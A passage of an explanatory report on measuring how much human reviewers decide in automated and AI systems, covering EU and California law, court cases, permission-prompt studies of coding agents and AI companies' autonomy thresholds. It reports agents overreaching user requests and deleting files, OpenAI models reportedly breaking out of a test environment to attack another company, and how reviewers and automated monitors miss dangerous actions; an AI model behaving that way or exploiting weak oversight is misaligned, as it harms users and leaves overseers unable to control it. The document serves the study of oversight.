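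The distinction keeps simple automation out of the higher AI tiers. A payment system that blocks transfers above £10,000 operates without human approval, but a person set the limit and could have predicted each refusal. An agent that decides which transfers look suspicious belongs in a higher tier, even if it blocks fewer.

### When the score is already the decision

The recruitment study concerns employers who used a tool themselves. The process can also be split between two companies, with one producing a score and the other acting on it, and each can then say that the other decides.

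The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on this question in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A woman whose loan application had failed asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave her only general information and maintained that lenders made the decisions. But the German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to a refusal.

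The EU judges held that producing the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. They worried that counting only the lender's refusal would leave a gap in protection. SCHUFA would owe the applicant no explanation because it hadn't decided anything, and the lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated. As Rijo points out, the ruling brought credit agencies within Article 22 as well as lenders.

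The judges didn't say how much reliance counts as drawing "strongly" on a score. At the imaginary bank, loan officers came to depart from a purchased score in only one case out of 200. That looks like drawing strongly on it, but a low rate of disagreement, like a high approval rate, doesn't prove that nobody read the files.

UK courts may take SCHUFA into account but aren't bound by it, because it was decided after the UK had left the EU's legal system. Article 22A's requirement to consider profiling supports a similar approach. The ICO is cautious about profiling because it is often so complex that reviewers struggle to explain or challenge its results. If so, a bank that buys a score it can't examine will find it harder to show that its staff are meaningfully involved.

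In February 2025, the same EU court made it harder to use secrecy as a defence. According to Rijo, it held that an organisation must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. If the organisation believes this would reveal a trade secret, it must put that claim to the authority or court rather than refuse to answer. An inspector checking an AI deployment would need a similar rule, given that Nate's founder allegedly used trade secrecy to justify hiding the app's automation rate.

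### The drivers Uber dismissed

Lenders hardly departed from SCHUFA's score, but Uber claimed that its staff had themselves decided to deactivate several drivers' accounts after its software flagged suspected fraud. It said that a specialist risk team had examined the cases, and a Dutch court accepted this in 2021. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023, ruling that Uber hadn't shown that the team's involvement was much more than symbolic.

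The ruling depended on what Uber could prove about its reviewers. Uber's failure to produce the evidence in effect counted against it, much as it would under a rebuttable presumption.

Winning such a case doesn't guarantee a prompt explanation. According to *Uber still dragging its feet on algorithmic transparency, Dutch court finds* (2023), a Dutch court found that Uber had failed to meet EU transparency requirements in a challenge by two drivers whose accounts it had terminated, partly by using automated flags.

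A much larger penalty followed in August 2026, when the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million. The French regulator CNIL, which worked on the case, describes in *Automated decisions* (2026) a "complete absence of human intervention" when Uber deactivated accounts over suspected fraud or low ratings. That is a stronger finding than rubber-stamping. Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that the fine would be the second largest under the GDPR and that Uber strongly disagrees with the decision.

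PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) reports that the conduct ran from 2018 to 2022 and that Uber has appealed. The drivers complained in 2020 and waited six years for this decision, and the appeal will take longer. PPC Land also notes that the European Commission has proposed rewriting Article 22 to permit more automated decisions, and that the new text would have changed the analysis of Uber's conduct.

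### California's definition

California applies a similar test through its definition of the technology. Its privacy regulator's rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Technology substantially replaces it if a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. Rijo reports that the rules will impose duties from 1 January 2027.

Human involvement counts only if the reviewer meets three conditions. They must know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision. They must review and analyse the output along with any other relevant information. They must also have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. A hiring manager who only glances at a red rating fails the second condition, even if they have the training and authority.

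These conditions largely match the ICO's criteria on competence, relevant data and authority, though the ICO is more explicit about timing and about reviewing every decision. California differs more from Europe in how it treats scores that influence a human decision. An earlier California draft also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, for instance by producing a score that the person uses as a key factor, but the regulator dropped this from the final rules. A lender that relies heavily on a score may therefore stay outside California's rules if a qualified person analyses the score and the rest of the file. In the EU, the SCHUFA ruling could still make the score an automated decision.

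### Better paperwork for the same click

A bank could turn the ICO's criteria into a checklist. It could write the clerk's authority into a job description, send the clerk on a half-day course, and add a checkbox to the screen that reads "I have considered the relevant data". The bank would then have a record of meaningful involvement for every loan, even though the only change in how the clerk handled each one would be an extra click.

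Legal scholars have a broader version of this worry. Schwemer and Koivisto's *A Warm Body in the Loop* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) argues that the EU's rules on human involvement risk creating only the appearance of oversight. Khan's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* (2026) reviews US state bills that require a "human in the loop". Some of these bills would excuse a business from disclosing its use of AI if a person had reviewed the result in any way. Khan warns that even a cursory review could then become an "escape clause".

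The worry is justified for authority, training and timing, because the bank can meet these criteria on paper through how it sets up the job. The manager in the ICO's hiring example had the right training but still rubber-stamped the decisions on the red candidates. An inspector who gave each criterion equal weight could judge that manager's involvement too favourably from the file.

But the criteria also cover what the reviewer does with the case, and organisations whose paperwork looked fine have failed on this point. The ICO disagreed with most of the employers it spoke to, even though they had dashboards and managers who selected candidates by hand, and Uber failed despite having a risk team. Both arrangements would probably have passed if the criteria did not require meaningful involvement.

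Records can also work against the organisation that keeps them. Suppose the bank's log contains a statement that a clerk weighed an applicant's income and debts, but a timestamp shows that the clerk had opened the file two seconds earlier. The statement is false, and it is specific enough for an inspector to disprove. The Information Commission has shown some interest in checks like this. In its November report on advertising, it told organisations to get evidence of their suppliers' controls and not to rely on labels or contractual assurances alone.

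Lawmakers could also require reviewers to do work that is harder to fake. Khan describes a 2026 California bill, SB 947, under which a manager who used an algorithm's recommendation to fire or promote someone would have to gather independent evidence about that worker. Inventing that evidence would take more effort than ticking a box, and would be risky if the worker could contradict it. An early version of another California bill, SB 1011, would have banned performance targets that push workers in critical infrastructure to accept a system's recommendations. A new Washington State law requires a physician to review any algorithmic decision that would deny a healthcare benefit. Hiring managers in the ICO's study were least likely to check unfavourable decisions of this kind.

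Independent evidence would be far too expensive for 10,000 job applications. Many employers would probably stop claiming human review and apply the safeguards for automated decisions instead. That would be reasonable, and the ICO explicitly allows it. Candidates would at least know that software had rejected them and how to challenge the decision.

Schwemer and Koivisto note that lawmakers rarely explain what human involvement is supposed to achieve. If the aim is better decisions, they suggest, error rates might be the right benchmark, and well-designed software may sometimes do better than a person. If the aim is to treat people with respect or to have someone answer for the result, a careful human review could be worthwhile even if it seldom changes the decision.

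The ICO's criteria for meaningful human involvement don't set a minimum catch rate, which is the share of wrong actions put before a reviewer that the reviewer stops. A clerk could read every file for ten minutes, write down reasons and still miss every mistake. The bank would have meaningful human involvement under data protection law, but its applicants would get the same loans and refusals as if the software had decided alone.

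## Measuring how much a human reviewer decides

To learn whether a reviewer makes a difference, an inspector needs to know how many of the system's mistakes the reviewer stops. Suppose the imaginary bank's loan agent proposes 1,000 changes in a week, and 50 are wrong because it misread a payslip or opened the wrong credit record. A clerk reviews 600 of the changes before they take effect, and the other 400 go through without review. If mistakes are equally common in both groups, 30 of the 50 reach the clerk. The clerk rejects 12 of those, so human review has stopped 24% of the 50 mistakes.

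*Coverage* is the share of consequential actions that reach a person before they take effect, which is 60% here. The *catch rate* counts only the wrong actions that reach the reviewer, and here it is 12 out of 30, or 40%. Multiplying the two gives the *stop rate*, the share of all wrong actions that human review stops:

stop rate = coverage × catch rate = 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24

Anyone with an approval log can usually calculate two simpler measures. The *approval rate* is the share of proposals the reviewer approves, and the *review time* is how long the reviewer spends on each one. The catch rate is harder to calculate because somebody has to know which proposals were wrong.

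Coverage depends on what counts as an action. The bank could raise its coverage by sending clerks thousands of corrected postcodes to review, so the definition includes only consequential actions. Someone still has to decide which actions are consequential, and Presto's 95% "non-intervention" rate illustrates the risk of leaving that decision to the company.

### When errors are not spread evenly

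The formula assumes that errors are as common among the actions people see as among the rest. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, ran an experiment that broke this assumption. People without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. In one group, an AI model allowed eight actions by itself and passed ten to the person, including all seven of these. Coverage was 56% and people stopped 54% of the seven, so the formula gives a stop rate of 30%. The real stop rate was 54%, because every wrong action reached a person.

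The formula can also overstate the reviewer's role when errors are unevenly distributed. In the hiring example, coverage was 30%, but nearly all the strong applicants whom the software had wrongly rated red were among those the manager never considered.

Human involvement may also fall as tasks become more complex. In its February 2026 study, Anthropic estimated that when other companies' agents used its models, a person was involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. If complex tasks also produce more mistakes, which seems likely, people are less involved in the tasks where mistakes are more common.

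An inspector who can estimate the share of *wrong* actions that reach a reviewer should use that figure instead of coverage. Without that estimate, the formula gives only a rough answer, and the inspector should ask how the organisation chooses what to send to reviewers.

Counting actions one at a time can also miss violations. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that an action can be acceptable in isolation and still complete something the user forbade. If the bank's agent may issue loans under £1,000 without asking, it could issue three £900 loans to the same applicant. Each loan is under the limit, so a tally of wrong actions might record no error.

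### What an approval rate can prove

Suppose a reviewer sees 1,000 prompts, of which 30 are bad. A perfect reviewer rejects those 30 and approves the other 970, an approval rate of 97%. A second reviewer rejects 30 prompts at random. This reviewer also approves 97%, but because only 3% of the prompts are bad, we should expect the 30 rejected prompts to include about one bad prompt and 29 good ones.

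The second reviewer might well pass the approval-log test in Hsu and colleagues' scheme, because someone who rejects proposals at random can also take time over them and occasionally edit one.

If an inspector can estimate how many errors there were, the approval rate sets an upper limit on the share the reviewer caught. For example, if 30 of 1,000 prompts were bad and the reviewer rejected only three prompts, the reviewer caught at most 10% of the bad ones.

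Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its programming agent approved 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in an earlier Anthropic engineering post. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click reflexively, but acknowledges that most of the prompts were probably for safe, routine commands. We can't tell from the 97% how much is due to reflexive clicking and how much to the commands being safe. Reflexive clicking also has more than one cause. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

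The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval. A plan describes what the agent will do before it starts, so a user can object to the approach without understanding each command. Some of those rejections were probably matters of taste, but many users seem to make their decisions when they review the plan and treat the later permission prompts as a formality. An inspector would need to examine both, because the prompts alone would understate how much these users decide, and the plans alone would show little about who checks the individual commands.

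Care in one kind of review doesn't reliably carry over to another. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. 67% of the rest said the same, a difference small enough to be chance. The answers are self-reported and the sample wasn't representative, but developers had little reason to exaggerate their carelessness. A bank that measured how well its clerks check loan amounts shouldn't assume they check changes of address equally well.

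### Prompts that nobody sees

An approval rate leaves out every action that never produced a prompt, so the 97% covers only the prompts that users had left switched on. According to Anthropic's August article, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks. About half of active command-line users had written a rule that automatically allows certain commands, and many of those rules were so broad that they effectively allowed anything.

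*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of coding agents harming people's files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, which lowers coverage. In 31, the prompt lowered the catch rate by giving the user too little information, typically showing a command without its effect on the files.

Outside its own products, Anthropic has to infer coverage. For the February study, it had Claude read almost a million actions in context and judge whether a person was involved in some way. Claude judged that one was in 73% of them. Anthropic treats this as an upper bound because manual checks showed that Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. However, the figure might miss cases where a customer's staff review the results later, which Anthropic can't observe. Being involved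 in some way is also a much weaker condition than reviewing an action before it takes effect.

Many organisations may lack the records to do better. Only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they logged or audited what their agents did.

### Seconds per decision

A 2023 lawsuit against the American health insurer Cigna centres on how long its doctors spent reviewing claims. Patients sued after the news organisation ProPublica reported on PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis"), which Cigna used when deciding whether to pay for treatment. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat*, ProPublica reported that Cigna used PxDx to deny more than 300,000 requests over two months in 2022, and that its doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that pace, 300,000 denials would take 100 hours. Courthouse News adds that one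 doctor reportedly denied as many as 60,000 claims in a month, which would take 20 hours.

In the *Joint Scheduling Report* (2025), a court filing by both sides, the patients argue that Cigna said physicians would decide whether treatment was medically necessary, but then denied claims in batches without evaluating each one.

Cigna disputes most of this. It called the ProPublica article "misleading and inflammatory", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna asks court to toss lawsuit accusing it of improperly rejecting claims*. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". It described PxDx as a simple process for common and relatively low-cost tests and treatments in a public statement quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*.

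In March 2025 a federal judge let part of *Kisting-Leung et al v. Cigna Corp., et al* go ahead, without ruling on whether the allegations were true. He dismissed claims by three of the six patients because, by Cigna's account, PxDx had never evaluated their requests.

If the 1.2-second average is accurate, it's hard to see how a doctor could have opened a typical patient's file, let alone considered it. A very short average review time can rule out individual review of most cases, although a few may still have received proper attention.

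If PxDx only compares each procedure with a fixed list of diagnoses, as Cigna describes, whoever wrote the list may have made the decision in advance. That would be a reason to put PxDx in a low autonomy tier, but it would not rebut the claim that Cigna had promised a physician's judgment on each request.

A long review time is much weaker evidence of how much a reviewer decides than a short one. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers a coding agent that sometimes produced code with a hidden defect. The code passed the checks supplied with the task, so participants could find the defect only by reading the code, thinking about the requirements or writing their own tests. They resolved 28 of 71 defects. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes when they caught a defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it, but some of the extra time presumably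 went on fixing the defect.

A rule that required two minutes per loan would also be easy to satisfy. The clerk could open the file, look at something else and come back. Measuring activity on the screen wouldn't solve this. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people who caught a defect spent a larger share of their time not typing than people who missed it (62% against 43%), probably because they were reading or thinking. Heart rate didn't distinguish the two groups, and eye movements didn't do so reliably.

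An inspector also cannot rely on asking the reviewers, because in 34 of the 43 tasks where participants missed the defect, they rated their confidence in the finished code at four or five out of five.

### Planting known errors

A *seeded test* measures the catch rate more directly. Someone places known errors among the real items and counts how many the reviewers catch. The bank could add fake applications with obvious mistakes to the clerks' queue, and set up the software so that approving one had no effect.

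Anthropic's August article describes a test of this kind, in which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to do coding tasks with Claude Code. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts.

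With so many testers, chance could shift the 13.6% by only about two percentage points either way. The bigger doubt is whether the result applies outside the study. The testers worked in an environment built for it and had no code of their own to lose, so they may have cared less than they would at work. They also knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which could have made them more careful. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people, and those who had got through 50 prompts may have been faster clickers from the start.

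Anthropic also had an interest in the result. It published the study to explain why it was replacing manual approval with an automated check as Claude Code's default, and in the same article it promotes the change as a way to leave its models running for hours. A low figure for human reviewers supports that decision. This is a reason to compare the figure with ones from outside Anthropic, though it doesn't make the figure wrong.

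Those other figures are higher. The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment caught 39% of hidden defects. In Yan's simulated day, people who had to approve every action stopped 60% of those that went too far. Yan's participants saw only 18 prompts, in plain language, and some may have approved an action that went too far because they liked it. For example, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, while only 21% let it post publicly that the user was travelling. A regulator therefore can't look up a standard catch rate for human reviewers. The rate depends on the task, the prompt and what counts as an error, so somebody has to measure it in the deployment.

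For a rough idea of how the formula applies to Claude Code before the default changed, take the 25% of sessions that started without permission checks as a coverage of 75%, and use the testers' catch rate:

0.75 × 0.136 ≈ 0.10

On these assumptions, permission prompts would have stopped about one dangerous command in ten. The prompts actually covered a smaller share of commands than assumed, because rules allowed some commands automatically, but users may have caught a larger share of the dangerous ones when working on their own projects. The calculation also leaves out people who watched the agent and interrupted it.

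### Choosing what to plant

The measured catch rate can depend heavily on which errors are planted. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study of six programming tasks, the share of hidden defects that participants resolved ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. A bank that planted only easily noticed errors could report an excellent catch rate. The planted errors should resemble the mistakes the agent actually makes, including those that reviewers find hard to notice.

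Timing matters too. Participants caught a hidden defect 12 times out of 24 when it came straight after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only once out of 11 when they did one task with correct code in between. The samples are small, but people seem to become alert after a failure and relax again quickly. If a bank planted ten errors in one morning, the clerks might notice the first and then look much harder for the rest. Spreading the errors over several weeks would better show how many they catch on an ordinary day.

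An inspector can detect a very poor review without planting many errors. If clerks miss all 20 planted errors, their true catch rate is probably below 14%, because at that rate they would have only a 5% chance of missing all 20 (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05). Telling a good review from a mediocre one takes more planted errors. If clerks catch 60 out of 100, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 70%.

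Some organisations can't plant errors safely, for example because an invented patient record might affect a real patient's care. They can check a sample of approved items instead. Suppose clerks approved 10,000 proposals and rejected 30, of which 20 were wrong. An independent team rechecks 500 of the approved proposals and finds four that the clerks should have rejected. That rate implies about 80 in the 10,000, so the clerks caught roughly 20 of 100 wrong proposals. This method uses the agent's actual mistakes, but it works only if the independent team can recognise them.

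Either method should also count good proposals that the reviewer wrongly blocks. A clerk who rejected every application would have a perfect catch rate.

### Why more prompts can mean fewer catches

Raising either coverage or catch rate may lower the other, although the formula treats them as separate numbers. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) describes a reviewer's attention as limited, so every routine prompt leaves less of it for a dangerous one. Suppose a clerk who must approve all 1,000 of the agent's changes catches 5% of the bad ones. If the bank instead sends the clerk 200 changes chosen at random, and the clerk catches 40% of the bad ones among them, the stop rate rises from 5% to 8%. It should rise much further if the bank picks the riskiest 200.

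Sending reviewers fewer prompts doesn't guarantee that they pay more attention, though. Another group in Yan's experiment wrote standing rules about what the assistant could do, and so saw about 11 prompts instead of 18. This group approved 67% of the overreaching actions they saw, compared with 40% among people who had to approve everything. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel they had already dealt with the risk. Yan treats this comparison as exploratory because people's rules affected which prompts they saw.

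Anthropic's February study concludes from similar evidence that rules requiring a person to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It argues that what matters is whether people can monitor the agent and step in. Fewer approval requirements would also suit Anthropic, which sells agents, but the evidence on fatigue gives the argument some independent support. However, the ability to step in is no better than a "reject" button if nobody uses it. A company that relies on monitoring should therefore test it in the same way, by planting errors and counting how many its staff stop in time.

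### Autonomy is not the same as risk

The automated check that replaced manual approval in Claude Code is a separate AI model. It evaluates each action that could do real damage, lets safe ones proceed and blocks the rest. Anthropic gave it the same dangerous commands that 1,053 testers had seen, and it stopped 937 of them, or 89.0%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers blocked only six commands that the check allowed, so adding their judgment to the check would have raised the total to 89.6%.

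Claude Code operates with more autonomy when the automated check, rather than a person, approves or blocks most actions. In this test, it would also have carried out far fewer dangerous actions. Autonomy tiers are based on who decides, so a deployment in a high tier can be safer than one in a low tier where a tired person clicks "approve".

Anthropic found the same pattern in real use. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. This comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled test because users chose which mode to work in, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. Another limitation is that an AI model graded the sessions.

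How well the automated check works depends heavily on what it has to judge. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested Claude Code's check and its equivalents in Codex and Qwen Code on ordinary requests that left something unsaid. In one, a user asks the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose, and the agent proposes deleting a colleague's. The three checks approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that went outside what the user was entitled to change. Claude Code's check had the lowest approval rate, 54%, though that figure is based on only 24 actions.

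In 132 of the 143 cases, the action broke a rule that appeared nowhere in the request or in anything the agent had read. When Yang and colleagues added a short statement of the rule, the checks approved only 8% to 26% of the same actions. So the 89% applies to commands whose danger is clear from the command itself. A person who knows who owns the files has information the software lacks, which is a good reason to keep people involved where nobody has written the rules down.

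Yang and colleagues also showed why false blocks matter. When they used a stronger model for Claude Code's check, it let through only one of the 24 actions, compared with ten for the usual model. But the stronger model had refused to answer, which Claude Code treats as a block. On a separate set of 224 legitimate actions, the check wrongly blocked 134, up from 23 with the usual model.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Willison (2026) agrees that constantly asking people for confirmation doesn't make them safe, but points out that the check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic itself recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

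The February study measured autonomy and risk separately. Claude rated each action from 1 to 10 for how independently the agent seemed to be working and for how much harm a mistake could do. Anthropic then averaged the ratings over groups of similar actions.

| What the agent did | Autonomy | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Routine checks that a computer system was running properly | 8.0 | 1.1 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 7.6 | 1.7 |
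| Retrieving patients' medical records for users who asked | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Moving containers of reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 2.9 | 4.8 |

The scores are an AI model's impressions, so they are useful for comparing actions but not as exact quantities, and some of the actions may have been simulations. Even so, a rule that based safeguards on autonomy alone would be stricter with the meeting reminders than with the chemicals, so a regulator needs both measurements. It also shouldn't let a good safety record lower the autonomy tier, because when a machine refuses someone a loan, no person has considered the case, however accurate the machine is.

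### What code and documents leave out

Seeded tests take time and need the organisation's cooperation. An alternative is to assess autonomy by reading the software's code. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, using ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source toolkit for AI agents. Three researchers scored each application's code on five attributes, including what actions the agent could take and whether it kept logs. They scored human involvement mainly by checking one setting, which controls whether the agent consults the user always, only when it is about to finish, or never. Seven of the ten applications got the highest autonomy score for human involvement.

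Code inspection takes few resources and doesn't require running an agent that might do damage. The researchers mostly agreed about human involvement, but much less about which actions an agent could take. Inspection could also catch some false labels immediately. For example, a bank's claim that staff approve every change is false if the software has no step for their approval.

Inspecting the code can't confirm that a label is right. In AutoGen, an agent set to "always" consult the user may still carry on after a delay if the developer has given it an automatic reply. An application can also have one agent that talks to a person while several others work without asking anyone. Cihon and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't cover how competent the people involved are or how they behave while the system is running. At best, code shows the highest coverage a deployment could have,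 and it doesn't show the catch rate.

Public documents contain even less information about how much a human reviewer decides. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (Presgraves, 2026) rates six AI systems on how far they direct themselves, five of them from public documentation and observed product behaviour. One person did all the scoring, including for the sixth system, which he had developed and used for about 11 months. That system scored well above the others. Presgraves discloses the conflict of interest and calls the other five scores provisional.

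Some measures called "autonomy" don't concern reviewers. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya et al., 2026) defines an agent's autonomy by how well it performs as tasks become more complex, which this field usually calls capability. A bank could cite a low score on such a scale as evidence of low autonomy, although applicants need a reviewer more when the agent makes more mistakes.

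## Autonomy thresholds in AI companies' own policies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also classify their most advanced AI models. Each has a published policy that requires stricter safeguards, such as tighter security or closer monitoring, for models that reach a certain threshold. All three have a threshold for AI that automates AI research. Anthropic's reason is that faster AI research could make other dangers, such as AI help with biological weapons, develop very quickly.

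These thresholds mostly concern capability, whereas the imaginary bank's tier depends on how much its clerks decide. The difference matters most inside the AI companies, where a model could answer engineers' questions in January and run experiments overnight in June without becoming any more capable.

### Anthropic's thresholds

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, the research threshold can be met in two ways. The first is that Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that AI capabilities are improving twice as fast as they would, or as they ever did for a sustained period, without much help from AI. For the second, automation must also be a plausible reason for much of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to speed up further.

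Doubling the rate of progress is a demanding condition. If a company normally triples both its training compute and the efficiency with which it uses that compute each year, it makes a ninefold annual gain. To double its rate of progress, it would have to make two years of gains in one, which is about 81-fold. Anthropic points out that doubling researchers' productivity wouldn't necessarily achieve this.

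No test score settles either question. Anthropic used to specify its tests in advance but stopped in October 2024, because fixed tests might miss new risks or trigger safeguards too early. In February 2026, it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier threshold for automating research, but acknowledged that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026). Two weeks later it rewrote the whole policy, and it has revised the research threshold twice since.

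A sceptic could conclude that Anthropic changes its autonomy threshold whenever its models get close to it. But Anthropic publishes each change and the reasons for it, and it released a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 even though it had decided that the model was below the threshold.

The research threshold measures the overall pace of research, not how far AI works without a person. In July Anthropic clarified that it would not count the threshold as crossed if AI tools greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it down enough to leave the overall pace unchanged. Anthropic could therefore let its agents run most of its experiments without anyone's approval and still be below the threshold. This makes sense if the aim is to detect runaway self-improvement, but an outsider can't tell from "threshold not crossed" whether people still make the research decisions.

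Another of Anthropic's thresholds concerns autonomy more directly. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate capacity to act autonomously and deceive, so that they could plausibly carry out sabotage with catastrophic consequences. Reliance and access depend on how a model is used, so a company could cross this threshold by giving an existing model more access. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first inside AI companies, where a model might influence how its successors are trained.

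### What happens when Anthropic's own use changes

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. Each report must cover all publicly deployed models and any internal model that Anthropic judges could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those in earlier reports. At a minimum, this includes any internal model it deploys for "large-scale, fully autonomous research".

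That phrase makes a model's use a trigger, but the policy doesn't define "large-scale" or "fully autonomous". If a researcher glances at an agent's plan each morning and clicks "approve", Anthropic could say that the research isn't fully autonomous, just as the bank could say that about its loans.

Anthropic must also publish an analysis between Risk Reports, within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than any model it has already analysed publicly. If a new model starts running experiments unsupervised on 1 February and Anthropic makes that determination on 1 April, the analysis is due on 1 May, three months after the use began. If Anthropic instead gave much wider access to a model it had already analysed, it could probably wait until the next Risk Report to cover the change.

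Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects most of the board. Those two bodies need to approve the report only if the company's case for going ahead depends heavily on how its risks compare with those from other companies' models.

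Anthropic's own classification also affects whether outsiders must check it. A full external review is required only if Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed the research threshold and the public report leaves out important information, or if the trust asks for one. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, welcomes the added transparency of the Risk Reports but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

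### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI won't deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. A model that reaches Critical needs safeguards during development too, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. Otherwise, a company could avoid the strictest duties by not releasing its most dangerous model.

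A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for AI self-improvement if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant. The Critical threshold is fully automated AI research. OpenAI would recognise it by either a capability (a superhuman AI research scientist) or a result (a new generation of models arriving in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running). *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an online critique, objects that nobody has defined "superhuman" in this threshold. It adds that self-improvement was the only risk category in GPT-5.5's safety documentation without external evaluators.

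OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, recommends the level and type of safeguards, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. The framework also covers significant agents that OpenAI uses only internally, if they are a large step up in capability. A large change in how OpenAI deploys an existing model can require a new assessment.

A dispute in July 2026 showed how much judgement these levels involve. OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and attacked another company, but OpenAI was treating its newest model as High for cybersecurity, one level below Critical. In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that if this wasn't Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. The article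 reports a possible answer, that Critical might require a more severe class of vulnerability. For a later model, OpenAI concluded from test results and expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical, which is a cautious use of the threshold because doubt counts towards the higher level.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. Version 3.0, from September 2025, set two of these levels for AI research. A model reached the acceleration level once people had used it to speed up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates. It reached the automation level if it could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost. Only the acceleration level therefore depended on how people had used the model and what resulted.

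Before the general release of a model at a critical level, a corporate governance body at Google must approve a safety case, a documented argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Google DeepMind (2025) extended this requirement to large-scale internal deployments of models at the research levels, because such deployments can also pose risk. In April 2026, version 3.1 of the framework added a set of "tracked" levels. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, considers the update an improvement overall but calls its new governance section thin and notes that the company still relies on internal judgement.

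| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger for the research threshold | A judgement that models could replace its researchers, or that AI has doubled the pace of progress | A judgement about a model's research ability, or about how fast new generations arrive | A judgement about what a model can automate, or how far its use has sped up progress (version 3.0) |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | A corporate governance body |
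| Does changed internal use prompt a new decision? | Sometimes, if Anthropic judges that a model adds significant risk | Sometimes, if the change is large enough to make the old assessment out of date | Yes, if a model at a research level goes into large-scale internal use |

### Why the companies start with capability

A company can test a model's capabilities before anyone depends on it, but it can learn how people use the model only afterwards. OpenAI describes its framework as a guide for spotting progress in capabilities and planning how to respond as new ones emerge. Some safeguards also take a long time to build, so work on them has to start before they are needed. Anthropic, for example, has research projects under way on protecting its models from the world's best-resourced attackers.

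A developer doesn't control every use of its model. Customers find new uses, and a thief who copied the model could run it without any reviewer. Capability limits the harm in all these cases, because a model that can't help someone make a biological weapon won't do so no matter how loosely it is supervised. Anthropic's policy therefore allows an early argument that a model won't commit sabotage to rely heavily on what the model can't do.

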